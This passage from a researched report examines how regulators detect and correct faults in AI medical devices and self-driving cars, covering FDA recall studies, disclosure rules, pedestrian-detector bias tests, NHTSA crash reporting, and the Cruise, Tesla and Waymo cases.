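| No indication either way | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices with missing information had almost the same recall rate as devices whose makers stated that they had done no study. If a lack of disclosure were the warning sign, the first group should have had a higher rate. This suggests that recalls are linked more closely to a lack of clinical testing than to a lack of disclosure.

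Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that are software alone. A scanner may need a recall because a part cracks, even if its machine learning model works perfectly. If hardware makers also report fewer clinical studies, the hardware could account for part of the difference in the table. The raw recall rate for devices with missing information is 2.8 times the rate for those with a study, but the estimate drops to 1.39 in the statistical model that adjusts for hardware and other characteristics.

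Lee and colleagues found a stronger relationship. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Their analysis adjusted for the type of company, the period of authorisation and the medical specialty, but not for hardware. It also grouped makers that did no validation with those that did some but left it out of the summary, so it cannot show whether recalls are linked to poor evidence or to poor disclosure.

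Recalls are also an imperfect measure of faults, because somebody has to notice a problem first. A faulty device may have no recalls because few people use it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But large companies may also have more customers to report faults and more staff to investigate them.

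### Time to recall and time to repair

The median time from FDA authorisation of a device to the start of its recall was 458 days. Because a fault may arise long after authorisation, this figure does not measure how quickly makers repair faults.

| Event | Date | Used in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA authorises a device | 1 January 2022 | Yes |
| The maker releases a faulty update | 1 November 2022 | No |
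| The maker notices the fault | 1 March 2023 | No |
| The recall begins | 4 April 2023 | Yes |
| The last hospital installs the corrected version | 4 May 2023 | No |
| The FDA terminates the recall | May 2024 | Only whether the recall was still open |

This device would have a time to recall of 458 days, and its recall would stay open for 13 months. But the maker completed the repair 64 days after noticing the fault. The two studies' data would not show when the fault began, when the maker noticed it or when the last hospital received the correction.

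When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall doesn't necessarily mean the device is unrepaired, because the FDA can terminate a recall long after it is completed. The GAO examined 3,934 recalls of medical devices of all kinds from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It found that the FDA missed its own three-month goal for terminating recalls in 74% of cases, which the GAO attributed to a staff shortage. The FDA terminated class I recalls an average of 263 business days, or about a year, after completion.

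Some of the 108 open recalls were therefore probably finished, while others may have left patients exposed to a known fault, but the count does not show which are which. A hospital has to check which version of the device it has installed to know whether it is safe.

### Recalls for gaps between groups

None of these studies reports a recall for a difference in performance between groups of patients. The review of 691 devices lists example reasons for the recalls of 40 devices, including flipped images, wrong doses, low sensitivity and software that could open another patient's scan. None of the examples mentions sex, age or race.

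Such a recall may still have happened. The international system that Ren and colleagues used to classify problems has 27 main categories, including software, output and usage, but none for unequal performance. A model that misses more disease in Black patients would probably be classified under "output", along with ordinary measurement errors. Finding such a recall would mean reading the notices one by one.

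A maker is also unlikely to recall a device for a gap that nobody has looked for. Among the 691 devices, the median test had 300 patients where the summary gave a number. Detecting a six-point gap, as in the earlier example, requires more than 1,000 patients in each group. Hospital reports of single missed diagnoses are also unlikely to reveal such a gap, for the same reason that a loan officer rarely notices one.

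### Updates within limits agreed in advance

A recall is a cumbersome way to improve a model that its maker can retrain every few months. Makers normally need a new authorisation before significantly changing a device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application.

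A plan has three parts, which an invented model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays can illustrate:

| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | We will retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner |
| Protocol for making them | Each new version must detect at least 90% of pneumonia cases in a fixed test set, and at least 88% in both men and women |
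| Assessment of their impact | Retraining could reduce accuracy on older scanners, so we will test those separately |

If a new version detects 92% of cases overall, 93% in men and 91% in women, the maker can release it under the plan, but not if the figure for women is 86%. The maker also can't use this plan to add lung cancer detection, because the FDA has not reviewed that use.

Such a plan could shorten the time between detecting a fault and correcting it, since the maker does not have to wait for another review. It can also set in advance how much accuracy a group of patients may lose, a kind of question that Upstart and its monitor could not resolve afterwards. But the plan permits changes without setting a deadline for them, so a maker that discovers a gap in accuracy between men and women could leave the old version in use unless another rule requires a correction.

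Lui and Wang note that the FDA's guidance recommends making information about the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements public. Hospitals could then check each update against that information. Without it, outsiders may find corrections made through updates harder to trace than recalls. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so the recall files may already lack some of the quickest repairs.

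### Disclosure rules in late 2026

The FDA has proposed a standard format for its public summaries. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card and shows how one would fit into a 510(k) summary. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, a lower priority than the A-list. Even after the guidance is final, device makers could decline to follow its recommendations.

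A second set of federal rules covers health record software, which often includes predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals rely on the certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that from January 2025, developers of certified software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information, including who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and its known risks. They also had to manage those risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the information had to be in plain language and disclose any use of specific demographic data.

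In October 2026 ONC issued a final rule, HTI-5, that removes the disclosure and risk-management requirements. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few amendments that follow on 1 January. The disclosure requirements will have lasted about two years.

According to its page on the proposed rule, ONC originally planned to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule drops only 14, so the agency abandoned many of the other cuts but kept this one. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC justified the proposal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. If few clinicians read the information, just as few people read the 2050 Calculator's documentation, the requirement may have cost developers money without protecting patients. But two years is a short time to demonstrate a benefit, and the argument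 does not apply to risk management, which can protect patients even if no clinician reads about it.

Under HTI-5, a hospital can still demand the same information in its contract with a developer. A large health system may get it, and could use it to plan its own tests. A small hospital that depends on one supplier for all its patient records has much less bargaining power.

Lee and colleagues propose a stronger rule for devices, under which an authorisation would lapse unless the maker produced data confirming that the device works. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, suggested a five-year limit in comments to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. A maker that published no evidence from clinical use could then lose the right to sell its device, even if no one had found a fault.

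## Autonomous driving: detection tests, crash reports and recalls

Reviews of medical device records found no recall prompted by a difference in performance between groups of patients. Evidence about such differences is also scarce for cars on public roads. Tests of whether pedestrian detection software misses some groups more often than others have used stored photographs, and regulators' files on crashes and recalls contain almost nothing about groups.

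### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in an image. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight widely studied detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections, taken by vehicle-mounted cameras. Two people labelled the pedestrians as male or female and as children or adults. One collection already had labels for skin tone. The researchers compared miss rates, the share of pedestrians in each group that a detector failed to find.

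They later revised the paper and gave it a new title, *Bias Behind the Wheel*. One of the main results almost disappeared.

| Difference in average miss rate (percentage points) | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Children compared with adults | 19.67 | 20.14 |
| Dark skin compared with light skin | 7.52 | 0.44 |
| Women compared with men, at night | 3.50 | 3.37 |

The skin-tone result in the first version was fragile because it depended on two of the eight detectors. YOLOX and RetinaNet had gaps of 30.71 and 28.03 points, while the other six averaged about 0.2. Both missed exactly 38.78% of the dark-skinned pedestrians, a coincidence that hints at a data-processing error. The researchers replaced the 7.52-point result in the later version, where the large gaps are gone. In dry weather, for example, YOLOX missed 4.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 3.5% of dark-skinned ones.

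The later figure does not prove that detectors treat skin tones equally, because only 789 of the labelled pedestrians had dark skin. For a detector that misses a quarter of all pedestrians, chance alone could shift the measured gap by more than three percentage points in either direction.

The result for children is much stronger. In the first version, all eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. To check whether the imbalance between 19,524 adults and 591 children had distorted the result, the later version repeats the comparison with only 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the adults, and the gap remained every time. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate detectors, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children in that check.

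Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size. Children fill fewer pixels, and the pedestrians that detectors missed also tended to be small in the image. The gap can still cause harm, since a car has to avoid small people too. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tests another eight detection methods. It examines whether gaps between groups persist among pedestrians of similar height in the image, and how detection changes when an object hides a particular joint, such as a hip or an ankle.

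Li and colleagues' suggestion that rain may reduce bias is doubtful. They base it on the fact that three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians no longer had a statistically significant age gap in rainy images. But the average gap was about the same, at 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 without it. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the sample contained only about 20 children, too few for the test to detect the gap reliably.

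Unequal treatment can also arise after detection. Human drivers yield less readily to some pedestrians than to others, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that general-purpose language and vision models can do the same when they make the driving decision. A car using such a model could detect all pedestrians equally well and still stop less often for some. The finding applies only to systems that leave that decision to such a model.

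### Why a photograph is not a drive

Li and colleagues tested published detectors on single camera images. Robotaxis such as Waymo's combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and skin tone should affect it less. A child still reflects fewer pulses than an adult at the same distance, so children could still be harder to detect. More sensors do not guarantee equal results. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases* reviews an earlier study in which detectors with thermal images generalised poorly because their training data were unbalanced.

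A car also gets many chances to detect the same person, but its misses are not independent. A child who is small and far away in one image is still small and far away a tenth of a second later. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a child in 26% of images would miss her in five consecutive images only about 0.1% of the time. The test images were also easier than many real scenes, because the researchers labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them.

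A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 showed that detection is only one part of the task. An Uber test car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road more than five seconds before the car hit her. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, the software kept changing its classification of her and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

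The photograph tests are therefore good evidence that a common type of model has trouble detecting children, but they tell us little about how often any commercial car fails to detect one. An auditor would need the company's own detection records to measure that.

### What companies must report after a crash

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports on crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Its order covers two types of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo robotaxis, do all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

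NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the deadlines since 16 June 2025.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report for this alone |
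| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

Less costly property damage also counts for an automated driving system if no other vehicle was involved or if the automated vehicle struck something. The system must have been engaged at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The five-day period begins when the company receives notice, which can come from a news story or a lawsuit even if the company has not verified it. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

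The previous version required companies to file a first report of a serious crash within one day and to report minor crashes that are now exempt. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the amendment significantly eases some duties but keeps the basic structure. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, describes the aim as a more streamlined process. The four extra days companies now have make little difference to a recall that takes months. Losing the reports of minor crashes could matter more, because a series of small collisions may reveal a fault before somebody is hurt.

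Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items an auditor would want: the version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that left a Missouri highway, and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another that crossed a median and killed a man. In both cases, Tesla's public filing showed that driver assistance was engaged, but Tesla had redacted parts of it. NHTSA can read the redacted parts.

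The reports are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because the order does not require companies to report how many miles their fleets have driven. If one fleet has 20 crashes in 40 million miles and another has 5 in 2 million, the second has fewer crashes but crashes five times as often per mile. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies have sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

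Companies also learn of crashes in different ways. A Tesla can send data over a mobile connection, but the company mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device deploys. NHTSA calculates in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes American police record. The agency also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's system had not detected. A manufacturer that relies on customers to report crashes may miss even more, and would look safer as a result.

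### From a complaint to a recall

The usual path to a recall has six steps, though a company can recall vehicles at any point:

1. NHTSA learns of a possible fault from a crash report, a complaint, the news or a petition. Anyone can petition. In September 2026 somebody sent in three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, and NHTSA opened a file sixteen days later (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).
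2. In a preliminary evaluation, its investigators ask the company for data.
3. If the concern remains, they begin an engineering analysis, which can include their own tests.
4. The company decides that a safety defect exists and files a recall report within five working days. If it refuses to recall the vehicles, NHTSA can order it to do so.
5. The company supplies a free remedy and reports how many vehicles have received it.
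6. If there is evidence that the remedy did not work, NHTSA can open a recall query.

The five-day limit is less helpful than it sounds because it starts only when the company decides that there is a safety defect, which may be long after an engineer first noticed the fault. No fixed deadline covers the steps before that decision. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation it had opened in 2022, because the demonstrated hazard was low.

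### Cruise: a report that left out the worst part

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next morning. They tried to play the full video but did not mention what happened after the impact. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole recording. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

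California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, learned of it from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Two weeks later Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software update that would keep a car still after a crash of this type.

Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that the company had set out to deceive them. But in a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and paid a $500,000 fine. It also agreed that year to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports.

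General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless passenger service, so nobody found out whether the new software would have worked in that service. The case remains the clearest one in which incomplete disclosure had consequences, but those consequences depended on the car's recording. Without it, officials might have had only Cruise's account and the memories of people at the scene.

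### Tesla: two million updates and an unanswered question

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and set many aside, for example because another driver was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, killing 14 people in total.

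For 109 of these frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 (7%) |

A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 145 metres in five seconds. The investigators also found that in 82% of the 135 incidents where they examined drivers' actions, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. They concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not keep drivers attentive enough, and called Tesla an outlier among makers of similar systems. The analysis does not depend on comparing crash rates, which would have been unreliable without good mileage data.

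Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023. The software update enlarged some warnings, monitored drivers more strictly in certain situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also offered a new way to switch Autopilot on, meant to keep drivers from thinking the car was still steering when it was not.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query on the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the agency's own preliminary tests. A letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), gives the details:

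- Twenty updated cars had crashed in the same three ways as before. Nine had hit something in front of them.
- With the cabin camera covered, testers could not find a difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.
- The new way to switch on Autopilot was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it on or off, even while driving.
- Tesla had released other updates for related problems without including them in the recall.

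Judging whether the update helped requires knowing how far the updated cars drove on Autopilot. Twenty crashes would be a low number over a billion miles but an alarming one over ten million. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update. With those figures, NHTSA could compare crash rates, although owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers.

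By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent installation rate, but it does not measure whether the update prevents crashes, and the recall file up to that date records no finding that it does. The fatal crashes that Lambert reported in September and October 2026 do not settle the question, because the filings are redacted and outsiders cannot be sure which Tesla software was driving.

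### Waymo: a fix that came before the recall

The third case involves robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. After a software release on 20 August 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on while its signals were still active.

The crash reports could not have revealed the fault, because a company has no crash to report under the order when its car passes a bus without touching anybody. The evidence came from a video filmed in Atlanta and from a school district in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

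The Austin school district documented 19 such incidents, including one in which a student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall.

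Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it five days later. It declined to suspend service near schools because it believed its latest changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo had released the new software on 5 November and finished installing it in every affected car on 17 November, so the recall recorded a correction already made. The investigation and the district's complaints may well have prompted that correction.

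More incidents followed in Austin in January 2026. The NTSB is investigating them, including one involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

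This does not prove that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. Roughly 12 school weeks passed between the faulty release and the completed update, and roughly 35 between the update and the query. If the cars drove equally far each week and the update changed nothing, about 74% of the incidents would fall in the later period. Even if the update had halved the rate, 59% still would. More people may also have been watching for incidents once the problem was in the news.

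A majority is therefore compatible with a partial improvement but not with a complete repair, which should have brought the number close to zero. The public cannot judge more exactly because NHTSA has not published the total, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, but this is weak evidence, since a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and an authority to act on it.

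Waymo handled two other faults more cautiously in 2026. Its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads or enter closed construction zones on freeways. In both cases, Waymo restricted where or when the cars drove while its engineers worked on the software. NHTSA records that all the cars affected by the flooding fault had an interim update by 20 April, before Waymo filed its recall report in May. The Austin schools had asked for this kind of restriction, which protects people even if the fix takes months or fails.

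### How long it takes to know that an update worked

| Date | Cruise: dragging after a crash | Tesla: weak driver monitoring | Waymo: school buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | Not public | Unclear, but the crashes reviewed go back to 2018 | 20 August 2025 |
| Detected | By 3 October 2023 | By August 2021 | By October 2025 |
| Disclosed | To the public, 24 October 2023 | August 2021 | By October 2025 |
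| Corrected | Recall in November 2023, with the driverless cars already out of service | From December 2023, and in 98.8% of cars by January 2026 | 17 November 2025, according to Waymo |
| Confirmed as corrected | Never tested in driverless passenger service | No finding on record up to January 2026 | No, and NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 |

Waymo installed its update in every affected car within 12 days of releasing it, but almost a year later NHTSA was still asking whether it had worked. Hospitals took years to adopt Epic's revised sepsis model, whereas the delay in driving is in confirming that an update works. Installation is quick, especially when the company owns the cars.

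Part of the delay is unavoidable because serious faults are rare. Suppose a fleet passes a stopped school bus once in every million miles. After an update, it would have to drive about 30 million miles without an incident before anyone could be 95% confident that the update had cut the rate by at least nine-tenths. At two million miles a week, that takes 15 weeks, counting only those when schools are open.

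A company's engineers can test an update before it reaches the road by replaying the recorded incidents with the new software, then parking a school bus on a test track and varying the light, the traffic and the angle of approach. These tests can expose a faulty update, though they cover only the situations that engineers think of. A recall report could state which tests the company ran, how many miles of driving would confirm that the update works, and what the cars will do in the meantime.

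### Who checks a driverless car

Four groups of people can supply evidence for an audit, and each can miss something different.

Each time a safety driver takes over, engineers learn about a possible fault, but they have to simulate what the car would have done next. Drivers' attention can also lapse. In the track experiments described earlier, some drivers hit an obstacle while looking straight at it, and the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash had been watching a video on a phone. When a company removes its safety drivers, it also loses their observations.

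When a driverless car's software has low confidence about something, such as whether a lane is closed, it typically sends a question to a remote worker, who answers from the camera images. An auditor can check a sample of the answers against the recordings. But the software sends no question when it is wrong with high confidence, so a log of questions leaves out some of the most dangerous errors. Remote workers can also give wrong answers, so their answers are part of the system under audit.

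A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For school buses, it might contain the following:

| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car remains stopped until the bus turns off its lights and folds its stop arm |
| Evidence | Replays of recorded encounters, track tests, and miles driven near schools |
| Assumption | The cameras can see the lights in rain and low sun |
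| What would disprove it | One confirmed illegal pass |
| Response | No driving near schools at the start and end of the school day until engineers find the cause |

The last two rows make the document a commitment, because without them a company can record each new incident in it and keep its cars on the road. A safety case could also include the claim that the car detects children as reliably as adults, which the company would then have to test.

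Outside assessors can examine the safety case for gaps. If the company chooses and pays them, they face the same conflict of interest as other contracted auditors. The NTSB is more independent because it chooses its own investigations and publishes its findings, but it can only recommend changes. NHTSA can compel a company to provide information and to recall its vehicles.

### Federal, Californian and British rules

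In the US, makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no agency approves them before sale, so federal oversight relies mainly on action after vehicles are on the road. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car met the standards, including its view that some did not apply (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

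California requires a permit at each stage, from tests with a safety driver to commercial driverless service. The state can suspend a permit, which is how it stopped Cruise 22 days after the crash, well before the federal recall. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices record violations even when there is no crash, which the federal reporting order does not cover.

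Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require authorisation before a car can drive itself. Its safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act makes it a crime for that company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. This covers the type of conduct seen at Cruise. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

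### Why no recall here concerns unequal detection

None of the recalls and investigations described above concerns whether a car detects some groups of people less reliably than others. They concern inattentive drivers, a car's behaviour after a crash, school buses, floods, construction zones, braking, speeding and certification. A few protect children in particular, but they deal with whether cars obey traffic law. A wider search might find an exception.

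NHTSA's Tesla investigation included a March 2023 crash in North Carolina in which a Tesla seriously injured a child who had just got off a school bus. The investigators noted that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child. They used the crash as evidence about driver attention, the subject of their investigation, and did not discuss whether Autopilot detects children less reliably than adults.

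Investigators have little legal reason to make that comparison. They must decide whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and a car that often failed to detect children would pose such a risk even if it missed adults just as often. The recall would then probably be recorded as a failure to detect pedestrians.

The reports that companies file under NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not support the comparison anyway. They identify a collision with a pedestrian but have no field for the pedestrian's age, sex or skin tone. Even with such a field, there would be far too few cases. The earlier sample-size example needed more than 1,000 people per group to detect a six-point gap, and auditors should not wait for that many pedestrians to be hit.

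The companies' driving records are a much better source. A robotaxi passes huge numbers of pedestrians without incident and records when it first detected each one. A company could label a sample of these pedestrians, then compare how far away its cars first detected similarly visible children and adults. It would have to protect the privacy of the people recorded, and labels for skin tone would be less reliable than labels for age. NHTSA could request the results under the same legal power it used to ask Tesla for its weekly mileage.
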